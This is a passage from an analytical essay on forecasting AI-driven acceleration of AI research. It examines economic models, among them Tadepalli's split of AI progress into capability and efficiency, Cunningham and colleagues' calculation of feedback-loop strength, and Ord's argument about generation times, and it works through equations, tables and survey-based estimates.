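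Some of the inputs were also old. Halstead had pointed out in August that the figures for computing and staff dated from the previous December. Halstead also said they did not fully account for a rumoured backlog of improvements in the main stage of training, which could push progress in 2026 above the trend.

Alternatively, the August model may have been roughly right and the figure of 1.7 too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that if experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast even with no change in AI's contribution. He also uses a survey in which OpenAI's median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the latest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. He estimates that these answers imply a labour speed-up of only about 1.3 and an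 overall speed-up of 1.10 to 1.12.

This is a useful check because researchers had to make a trade-off instead of naming a multiple. But it measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already a capable model, and the respondents worked for a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be a little higher than the survey implies. Under the August model, a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.3 would have been far less surprising.

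Tadepalli also objects that METR studied only how much AI speeds up AI research, while the model treats general expertise as another milestone on the same path. If progress in law or medicine depends on data that AI researchers cannot produce inside their own company, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive on schedule without general expertise following soon after. The Anthropic findings give people who expect that bottleneck no reason to change their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts more of the update but still puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier.

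### People's part in the dates

In the AI Futures Model, people contribute coding labour until AI can do all of it, and they choose experiments until AI chooses as well as they do. Under the current definition, the superhuman AI researcher arrives at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This comparison leaves out mixed teams, so some people could still be useful to a company at that point, but in the simulation, the human role in research ends at this milestone.

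The model has no equivalent role for people who approve training runs or check new systems. Before August 2026, the forecasters had not agreed whether their dates allowed for government intervention or other deliberate delays. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* resolved this by making every forecast conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that the take-off must take at least six months, to allow for steps missing from the model that might have to happen one after another. Those steps could include some human ones, but he was not modelling a decision to wait.

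The forecast assumes that companies and governments do not deliberately slow AI development, but its authors hope they will. The November update calls for companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development because the companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If companies or governments followed that advice, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive years after 2027, and the delay would not show that the model was wrong about the technology.

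### Revision in both directions

A forecaster can reasonably move a forecast later and then earlier, since one who always moved in the same direction would be ignoring a predictable error. The published reasons for each change also let readers see which changes came from evidence. But the size of the changes weakens the case for relying on any particular date. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030. By November, he expected a more advanced system in 2027, after an assessment that relied most on METR's subjective estimate of AI's share.

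Other forecasters have also misjudged the pace of AI progress. Davidson's compute-centric model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040, but the AI Futures Project reports that newer data on computing and algorithms move the prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters, AI experts and he himself all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. AI 2027 was unusual in predicting faster progress than occurred on most of its measures.

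The agreement between the three methods in August now looks like weak support. The forecasters had chosen the inputs for all three, and acknowledged that they might unconsciously have favoured values that fitted their existing views. One later measurement moved all three estimates by years. A result to which the model assigned a probability of less than 4% could still be bad luck, but the forecasters looked for a mistake, and they were probably right to.

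The mistake may be close to the one they corrected in December 2025. Their biggest change then was to reduce how much AI helps before it fully automates coding, and the November evidence suggests that the model was too cautious about this same effect. Adding diminishing returns was still the right correction, and going back to the old equations would restore a real error. If METR's estimate holds up, the new model needs a different reason for AI to contribute so much so early, and they have not yet found one they are confident in.

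## A model in which people keep a shrinking share of the tasks

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli assumes that people keep some research tasks at every level of technology, though their share shrinks. His model therefore has no date at which the human role in research ends, unlike the AI Futures Model. He asks whether progress can keep accelerating anyway.

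### Why the remaining human tasks set the pace

The model draws on economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower industries that nobody can do without take up more of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this to automation. Suppose that producing something takes many different tasks, and that doing more of one cannot easily make up for doing less of another (an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1). As machines keep improving at their own tasks, each improvement then adds less to total output, and the tasks left to people come to limit it. In one of the paper's simulations, machines eventually do nearly every task, yet labour still earns about two-thirds of all income.

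Automating one more task is like having better workers but fewer machines, an effect that Aghion and colleagues call surprising. People can concentrate on the remaining tasks, so each gets more attention, while the machines are spread over more tasks. Suppose AI took over a tenth of the remaining research tasks every year, and there was no shortage of machines to do them. With σ at 0.61, the value used in GATE, the same human staff could then support about 31% more research each year.

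Aghion and colleagues find that steady automation of this kind gives steady exponential growth, even if the number of researchers never rises. With σ below 1, growth in their model becomes explosive only if machines do every task. But their model takes the pace of automation as given. Tadepalli instead has automation speed up as AI progress does, and growth can then accelerate even though some tasks always need a person.

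### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli objects that the usual Jones equation adds all research labour into a single number. Taken literally, this means that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and also finds it implausible that many copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

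He therefore measures AI progress in two ways. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency, ν, is the amount of AI research work that a unit of computing yields on those tasks. Both depend on A, which here stands for the general level of AI technology:

α = 1 − A^(−μ)

ν = cA^η

When A rises by 1%, the share of tasks that need a person falls by μ% and efficiency rises by η%. These terms differ slightly from everyday use. For example, if a new model writes better code at the same cost, that counts as a gain in efficiency, because AI could already write code.

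The number of human researchers, L, stays fixed, and so does the computing available to run AI, Z. The AI workforce, counted in equivalents of a human researcher, is X = νZ. If people do only the tasks that AI cannot, total research effort is

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This is GATE's rule for combining people and AI, applied to research. It holds while each automated task has more labour on it than each human task. When that is no longer true, people go back to helping with the automated tasks, and R equals L + X.

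With σ at 0.61, the rule gives these amounts of research effort, as multiples of what the human staff could do alone:

| AI workers per human researcher | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |

The 50% column shows the bottleneck familiar from GATE. However large the AI workforce grows, effort stays below

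L (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

A small version of this has happened at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Across the top row, AI labour is the limiting factor. With ten AI workers per person, raising AI's share of the tasks from 90% to 99% gains nothing, because the same computing has to cover more tasks. Total effort cannot exceed L + X, so an AI system that could do every task would still make little difference if the company could afford to run only a few copies.

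### Both conditions have to hold

As A rises, the AI workforce grows in proportion to A^η, and the ceiling set by the human tasks grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research effort follows whichever grows more slowly. Call the smaller exponent m. Putting R ∝ A^m into the Jones equation gives

Ȧ/A = δR^λ A^(−β) ∝ A^(λm − β)

The growth rate keeps rising only if λm is greater than β. Since m is the smaller of the two exponents, each of them has to pass the test:

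r_E = λη/β > 1

r_C = λμ / ((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns, r_E, are the familiar r, measured by the cost of running AI. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the ceiling set by the tasks people still do doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Even a very high value of one cannot make up for a low value of the other.

As in the simpler equation, extra people or chips can change the speed of progress but not whether it keeps accelerating. If the human tasks limit research, doubling the human staff eventually doubles research effort. If AI labour is the limit, extra people eventually make almost no difference, and only extra computing helps.

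Forethought starts its analysis at the point where AI can do all the research, but Tadepalli's model doesn't require full automation. In his equations, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero, and acceleration depends on how quickly it shrinks. A company or government that treated full automation as the warning sign could therefore get the warning after the acceleration, or never get it.

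### Turning time horizons into a share of the work

Nobody outside the companies has a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. The nearest thing is in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), in which Anthropic rated how far AI had taken over the company's research. Anthropic published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the individual tasks and ratings in his model.

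He uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that an AI system with a horizon of h can do every task that takes a person less than h, and none that takes longer. He weights tasks by the hours people spend on them, so a ten-hour task counts as much as ten one-hour tasks. To convert a horizon into a share of the work, he needs to know how research hours are spread across short and long tasks.

For this he takes the 96 METR tasks with measured human completion times. He fits a Pareto tail, a curve on which every doubling of task length removes the same fraction of what is left, to those longer than four hours:

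1 − α = F₀ (h/4)^(−k)

F₀ is the share of hours in tasks longer than four hours, and k sets how quickly the share falls at longer cutoffs. He estimates that k is 1.31. Since 2^(−1.31) is about 0.4, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

In the METR sample, 74% of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours. Starting from there, three doublings of the horizon give:

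| Time horizon | Work left to people | Work AI can do | Ceiling on research effort, as a multiple of people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 74% | 26% | 2.2 |
| 8 hours | 30% | 70% | 22 |
| 16 hours | 12% | 88% | 230 |
| 32 hours | 5% | 95% | 2,300 |

The curve fits the sample approximately, putting 30% of the hours in tasks longer than eight hours, compared with 37% in the sample. The table still shows why raising capability is so effective in this model. Each doubling of the horizon raises the ceiling about tenfold, though the company needs enough AI labour to get close to it.

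### What the data give

When past growth was roughly steady, both returns can be worked out from growth rates:

r_E = g_ν / g_R

r_C = k s g_h / ((1−σ) g_R)

Here g_ν, g_R and g_h are the continuously compounded yearly growth rates of efficiency, research staff and the time horizon, respectively. The value of g_h is 1.93, which corresponds to METR's doubling time of 131 days. Some of the horizon's growth came from larger training runs, which would stop if the supply of chips did. Tadepalli attributes a share s of 46% to software. On software progress alone, the horizon would double about every nine months.

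Efficiency growth of 0.92 and staff growth of 0.86 give efficiency returns of 1.07. Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns, r_E | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns, r_C | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of draws that meet both conditions when the inputs come from ranges chosen to span the published estimates. He warns against reading it as the probability of an intelligence explosion, and thinks the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. The finding that efficiency returns are the tighter condition is firmer, since they were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws.

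An efficiency return of 1.07 would also produce only a very weak explosion. In the long run, the growth rate would double only after cumulative research, net of duplicated work, had grown about 20,000-fold, so growth would be exponential for most practical purposes. But the two conditions don't measure how much progress speeds up along the way. With 100 AI workers per researcher, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 90% multiplies research effort by about 12, which would be a dramatic increase even if growth later slowed.

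### Efficiency is the number to measure

Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Using METR's newer doubling time of 110 days would raise the capability returns to about 4.1, but this makes no difference while efficiency is the tighter condition.

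The figure for efficiency growth averages four estimates that differ widely. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of running open-weight models, which anyone can download, at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. After an adjustment for cheaper hardware, those models became about 3.2 times as efficient each year. The other half goes to three estimates based on training, one of which is only 9% a year. Using the price estimate alone would raise r_E to about 1.4, and using Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold yearly progress in training would raise it to 2.7.

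Even the price estimate doesn't quite fit the forecasting model. It covers only April 2024 to November 2025. Companies can also make an AI model cheaper to run by spending more on its training. If this caused part of the fall in prices, the fall would be harder to repeat with a fixed stock of chips.

Because the margin is narrow, Tadepalli concludes that a government could prevent a software intelligence explosion by limiting efficiency progress. At his central estimate, cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough. Efficiency progress is a sensible target if the model is right, but the 6% figure is unreliable because it depends heavily on how fast efficiency is growing. If efficiency were growing tenfold a year, the returns would have to fall by 63%. A regulator would also need a reliable measure of the quantity on which the published estimates differ most.

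### Are long tasks the hard ones?

The estimate of 3.45 for capability returns appears to leave a comfortable margin, but most of that margin depends on how well METR's tasks represent AI research. Tadepalli's curve implies that the best public models, which have time horizons of up to 27 hours in METR's latest measurements, could already do about 94% of research work.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's ratings for August, says that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the company's research and development work. AI led 26% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously, so the automated share was still zero by a strict reading of "can do".

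Tadepalli's condition uses only the rate at which the human share falls, not its level, but the estimates of that rate also disagree. Even if every task that Claude led counts as automated, the human share at Anthropic fell from just over 99% to 74% in six months, a yearly rate of about 0.6, while the horizon trend implies 2.5. With a rate of 0.6 and his other central values, the formula gives capability returns of about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion.

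That calculation is rough, because it relies on two observations and Claude did the rating. The human share may also fall faster later on, because early gains in a system's horizon affect only the shortest tasks, which make up a small part of total hours. The calculation is still the only direct measure of the quantity in the model, and it removes the comfortable margin.

The Pareto tail is also based on little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5, whereas research projects often last for months. If the tail starts at one hour instead of four, k falls to 0.52, and each doubling of the horizon automates 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. With that change alone, the capability returns would be about 1.4. They would be about 1.3 if, instead, human and AI tasks were useful only in fixed proportions (σ = 0), a possibility Tadepalli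 includes because nobody has estimated σ between research tasks. With both changes, the returns would fall to about 0.5.

As a cross-check he cites GDPval, a set of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations. Its tail index counts tasks and his counts hours, so, as he notes, GDPval's 1.34 is not directly comparable with his 1.31. In a pure Pareto distribution, weighting by hours lowers the index by exactly one, because the rare long tasks contain so much of the work. GDPval's index would then be 0.34, each doubling of the horizon would automate only 21% of the remaining hours, and capability returns would be about 0.9. GDPval therefore does not support his estimate, though its tasks are too different from AI research to provide a better one.

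A more basic problem is that a task's length may be a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. Choosing which hypothesis to test, one of the weak links that Jones describes, might take a good researcher ten minutes, so in the model it would be one of the first tasks to be automated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days, and that there are no data on which tasks are likely to stay hard to automate. METR's tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and need little outside context, unlike the parts of research where AI has most trouble.

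If AI could never do a few of the tasks, the capability condition would eventually fail, however fast the horizon grew. The fewer such tasks there were, the less this would matter. If 2% of the work always needed a person, the growth in research effort would not meet the formal definition of an explosion, but effort could still rise to about 23,000 times what the human staff could do alone before reaching its limit.

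### The missing experiments

This model uses computing power only to run AI researchers. Tadepalli says that it omits experimental compute, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. In practice, the same chips also have to run the experiments and train the next model. Cunningham and colleagues treat a shortage of each kind of computing as a separate way for the feedback to weaken.

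Adding experiments would weaken the model where it is already weakest. If research depended equally on labour and a fixed supply of experimental compute, and each could partly substitute for the other (σ = 1), both returns would halve, to about 0.5 for efficiency and 1.7 for capability. Correcting for the fast growth of experimental compute in the historical data would lower them further. If labour and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, as in the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, an explosion on fixed chips is impossible even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. Tadepalli presents his work as a theory of what AI labour can contribute, and the 49% should be read that way.

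The model also leaves out an effect that would favour an explosion. In the AI Futures Model, an AI system with better research taste than any person could partly make up for a shortage of computing, but here it would count only as more efficient at that one task. Tadepalli acknowledges this gap and says a different model would be needed if AI came close to doing all the research.

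## A calculation of whether the loop sustains itself today

Tadepalli's conditions concern the long run, when people do only a small share of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether slightly more capable AI models would give researchers enough extra help today to keep progress accelerating. In their September 2026 calculation, the feedback has a little over half the strength needed.

They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for everything from slight feedback to fully autonomous research. Instead, they ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising while human staff, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. This acceleration can begin before AI does all the research, and it can end.

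### Three responses multiplied together

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. Elasticities along a chain multiply. If better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort, multiplying those two elasticities gives the effect of better algorithms on research effort.

Let ε_C be the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, and ε_R the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability. In the Jones equation, a 1% rise in efficiency changes the amount of new progress by (1 − β)% directly and by λ·ε_R·ε_C% through the extra research effort. The growth rate rises if the two together come to more than 1%:

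(1 − β) + λ ε_R ε_C > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

r × ε_R × ε_C > 1

where r is again λ/β, the returns to research effort. In the simplest model of fully automated research, effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and only r matters. Cunningham and colleagues' version also works for a company where people still do most of the research.

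### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent found

They use their estimate of 1 for r. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scores of past models give an ε_C of about 6.5, so doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

That assumption fails if better algorithms help only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest many do. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available training compute. With a fixed stock of chips, ε_C would then drop to zero at that limit and the loop would stop.

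They have almost no direct evidence on ε_R, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Since 1 / (1 × 6.5) is 0.15, each ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. The choice of index doesn't affect the result, because on a scale with points half the size, better algorithms would add twice as many points and each point would need to raise productivity by only half as much.

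To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points less. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which gives

ε_R = ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. The product of the three terms is then 0.56, or nearly 0.6 with the rounded figure.

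At that strength, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, which raise research effort by 48%. With r at 1, the extra effort eventually produces a little over half of another doubling, which in turn produces about a third of one, and so on. Including the original doubling, the total approaches 2.3 doublings as the effect fades. AI can therefore speed up progress substantially without making the acceleration self-sustaining.

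The fourfold figure is the weakest input. The Decoder traces it to a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees. The median answer was four, which Anthropic itself thought was a bit high. The survey was about Mythos Preview, not Claude Opus 4.8, so the uplift and the 16 points are for different models. It also covered only labour uplift. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If staff also account for a third of research effort, a fourfold labour uplift raises effort by only 59%, and the product drops to 0.19.

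Naam (2026) uses the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and concludes that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A product of 0.19 would have to rise about fivefold, which is at the low end of that range. Even with Cunningham and colleagues' 9%, which is deliberately generous to the case for acceleration, the loop does not sustain itself.

### How much depends on r

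Different values of r give different answers, even with the same survey result:

| r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop, with the fourfold uplift counted in full | Strength if staff are a third of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.39 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. With the uplift counted in full, that estimate alone would reverse the paper's conclusion. The loop passes the threshold once r reaches about 1.8, a value within most of the published ranges. If staff account for only a third of research effort, no value in the table brings the loop close to the threshold.

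In a July research note from METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They see several ways an acceleration could fade, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long, fast acceleration.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI's usefulness rose quickly. If the first eight of the 16 points made researchers only 10% more productive, the last eight must have raised their productivity by about 16% per point, just above the threshold, for the total to reach a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to keep increasing. They cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

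Other feedback loops would add to the total. More capable AI can find ways to run AI more cheaply, which gives a company more AI labour on the same chips. If the main loop has a strength of 0.56, this second loop would need a strength of 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Cunningham and colleagues think it is weak at present, based on METR's NanoGPT comparison. They leave the economy-wide loops out of the calibration because those take longer.

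### Reading importance from the budget

In this calculation, human labour is one of three inputs to research effort, alongside compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Nobody can directly observe how much each input contributes, so Cunningham and colleagues use its share of spending as a proxy.

A company that wants the most research for its money will shift spending between inputs until the last dollar on each buys the same amount of research. At that point, an input's elasticity equals its share of the budget. If staff take a third of the budget, 1% more staff raises research effort by a third of 1%. Growth in total effort is then the average growth of the inputs, weighted by spending:

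g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

S is each input's share and g is its growth rate. L, E and K stand for staff, experimental compute and the compute used to run AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute both triple each year, so the split between them does not affect the result. They leave out K because its share was probably small.

That omission is becoming harder to defend. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If this compute made up only 5% of research spending while growing at that rate, total effort would be growing over a third faster, and r would fall from 1 to 0.73 unless efficiency was also improving faster. We don't yet know whether it was, because the efficiency estimate dates from 2024.

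Spending shares offer a second way to estimate ε_R. If a more capable AI researcher is worth some number of less capable ones, then ε_R is that exchange rate multiplied by the share of spending that goes to running AI. The paper derives an exchange rate of 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point from older work on trading training compute against running compute. Even at 0.3, running AI would have to take about half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold, and about 29% to match the survey's 9%. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget on running AI would fall just short of the threshold. These figures suggest the staff survey overstates the loop's strength, although the exchange rate is based on 2023 estimates and much weaker models.

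This calculation assumes that companies spend optimally. If they do not, a budget share reflects only what managers believe an input is worth. A 100-fold rise in six months suggests that OpenAI had not settled on the right amount of AI labour, and a company still catching up will have too low a share. The share could also be too high if managers buy AI labour because it is fashionable.

Even if a budget is allocated optimally, its spending shares indicate only the effects of small changes in inputs. If AI labour became abundant, human tasks that are cheap but indispensable would matter far more than their share of today's spending suggests.

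### Putting in the November figures

Cunningham and colleagues published before METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Their formula can be updated with the later figures, but the resulting estimates are rough and are not their own.

On the AI Futures Project's reading of the assessment, AI alone made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If software normally supplies half of progress, software progress must have become 2.4 times as fast, so AI must have raised research effort about 2.4-fold. The models of October 2026 were at least 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average gain in research effort was at most 5.5% per point. The strength of the loop is then at most 0.36 if r is 1 and at most 0.53 if r is 1.5.

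Anthropic could therefore be improving its models about twice as fast as before without the acceleration being self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* independently derives a closely related threshold and makes the same distinction. It concludes that a benchmark curve cannot show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining without separate estimates of the feedback and of how quickly research is getting harder.

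Research effort seems to have responded more strongly to recent gains in the models than it did on average. Between March and October, the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 4 to 12, the figure Cotra cites. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour, that increase multiplied research effort by about 1.8. If the models gained about six points in those seven months, as their earlier pace suggests, each point raised effort by about 10%, compared with 5% per point over the earlier 16 points. The loop's recent strength would then be about 0.65 if r is 1, and almost exactly 1 if r is 1.5.

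I put more weight on the increase than on either level, because the October figure comes from informal polls and the six points are an extrapolation. If the models improved by more than six points, the gain per point was smaller.

### Acceleration in work that is easy to check

A loop stronger than 1 need not transform the economy, because the feedback requires AI to get better at improving algorithms but not at law, medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which helps with AI research, from broad capability, which determines AI's effect on economic output. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic progress includes only narrow capability.

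Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows 10% faster after every doubling, but each doubling adds 20% less to broad capability than the one before. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate of broad capability by 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, so that rate falls by 12% each time even though the doublings come faster.

This could happen if ordinary tasks need data that better algorithms cannot replace. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it in subjects such as software, games and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. AI might solve old mathematical problems while improving slowly at messier work.

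The division is not absolute. An AI system working only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, or one that keeps learning after release. Either could help with the tasks that had fallen behind.

### Growth spurts

AI may also speed up only part of the work of improving algorithms. In the paper's example, training a model requires two processes whose computing costs add, so overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each:

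1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI helps researchers improve the second process but not the first. Suppose each initially uses 50 of 100 units of computing. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55 units, and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Making it a hundred times as efficient lowers the total only to 50.5. Overall efficiency can never more than double, because the first process still uses 50 units.

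The loop weakens long before it reaches that limit. A 1% improvement in the second process initially raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but once that process is ten times as efficient, a further 1% improvement adds only 0.09%. If the loop through the second process starts with a strength of 1.2, its strength falls below 1 once that process is 1.4 times as efficient as at the start. Overall efficiency would stop accelerating even sooner, if it accelerated at all.

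A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves is close to its limit. If the low-level programs that run a model's calculations already use half of a chip's capacity, perfect programs could at most double the speed.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes little compute, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, and less with new model designs, which researchers have to test in expensive training runs. A company could see rapid gains for several months, and even measure a loop strength above 1, before design became the bottleneck. Progress would not accelerate further until AI could help with design too.

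### What companies could publish

Much of the uncertainty concerns facts that AI companies already know or could measure. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like to see:

| Quantity | Public evidence | Data requested |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates with uncertain training compute for models since 2024 | Training compute of newer models |
| Human labour | Total headcount | Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately |
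| Experimental compute | Estimates of its share of all research computing | Spending on it over time and by research area |
| Running AI for research | Almost none on spending | Spending on it over time and by research area |
| Total research effort | Estimates of spending on computing, without a trend over time | Yearly research spending and an index of input prices |
| Effect of capability on research | Staff surveys and counts of code | Randomised trials of how much extra capability helps, and results from autonomous AI on real training problems |

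They need the price index because computing gets cheaper quickly while wages do not, so spending can rise much more slowly or quickly than the amount it buys. They would also like companies to report what share of their technical advances AI produces.

The last row of the table is the most valuable because ε_R has the least evidence of any input. METR's pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 is close to the trial they want, but a company would have to repeat it across the rest of its research.

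Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, and Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, among other material, from METR's assessment. A breakdown of staff and a price-adjusted total for research spending would probably reveal less to competitors, and would at least narrow the range for r.

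## How long each round of improvement takes, and where human review enters

The strength of the loop determines how much further progress an improvement produces, but not how soon. A better training method speeds up research only after a company has tested it, trained a model with it and put that model to work. Ord calls the time this round takes the generation time, and argues that it largely determines how explosive an intelligence explosion can be.

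### Growth that overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity

With A raised to a fixed power, as in the Jones equation, every superexponential curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord's counterexample uses a logarithm instead:

Ȧ = A log A

The percentage growth rate, Ȧ/A, is now log A. It rises with A and eventually exceeds any constant rate, so A overtakes every exponential. To see why A stays finite, write B for log A. The rate of change of log A is Ȧ/A, so the equation becomes Ḃ = B, which is ordinary exponential growth. If log A grows exponentially, then

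A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

and this is finite at every date.

Suppose A starts at 2 and log A doubles every year. After one year A is 4, after two it is 16, then 256, then 65,536, and after five years about 4.3 billion. The first doubling of A takes a year, the second seven months and the third five months, and each later doubling is shorter than the one before. The first n doublings take log₂(n + 1) years in total, so a thousand take about ten years and a million take about twenty. This total grows without limit as n increases, so there is no date by which A has doubled infinitely many times.

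Growth that reaches infinity can be much slower than this for a long time, so whether growth is singular is a poor guide to its speed over the next few years. With λ = 0.6, r = 1.2 and the same first doubling time of one year, A would double about six times in five years, compared with 31 times in the case above, but would still reach infinity after 15 years.

Ord suggests that the logarithm could arise if A is the number of AI researchers, since each might contribute slightly more as the population grows and there are more colleagues' results to draw on. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation for a similar reason, and because it avoided an infinity he found hard to believe in. But a little duplicated work, or ideas getting a little harder to find, would easily make the equation no longer fit. Ord would have considered the equation little more than an interesting footnote if real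 feedback loops had no delays.

### Why the rounds have to shrink

In a continuous equation, each improvement immediately helps produce the next. For example, if Ȧ = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years, A reaches infinity after one year. If improvements instead arrive once a year, and each round adds A² to A, then A is only 2 after one year, followed by 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This growth is still superexponential, but A stays finite because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount.

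To reach infinity, the loop has to complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers taking over the work behind Moore's law. Their first doubling of computing speed takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

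If every round took two years, only two would be complete by then. It is also possible for rounds to shrink towards zero too slowly:

| Rounds completed | Years elapsed if every round takes 2 years | If round n takes 2/n years | If each round takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.2 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 20 | 5.9 | 3.996 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 15 | just under 4 |

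In the middle column, the rounds become arbitrarily short, but their total length grows without limit. Ord proves that singular growth requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and that A eventually passes every finite level. If rounds shrink as 1/n, even multiplying A by 2^A each round produces no singularity. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, adding just 1/n to A in round n is enough to produce one.

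Most forecasts report doubling times, which combine the length of a round with the size of its improvement. If rounds stay the same length while their improvements keep getting larger, the doubling time falls towards zero without a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date, although an economist using the standard equation might expect the curve to become vertical. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from growth over a limited period, and suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

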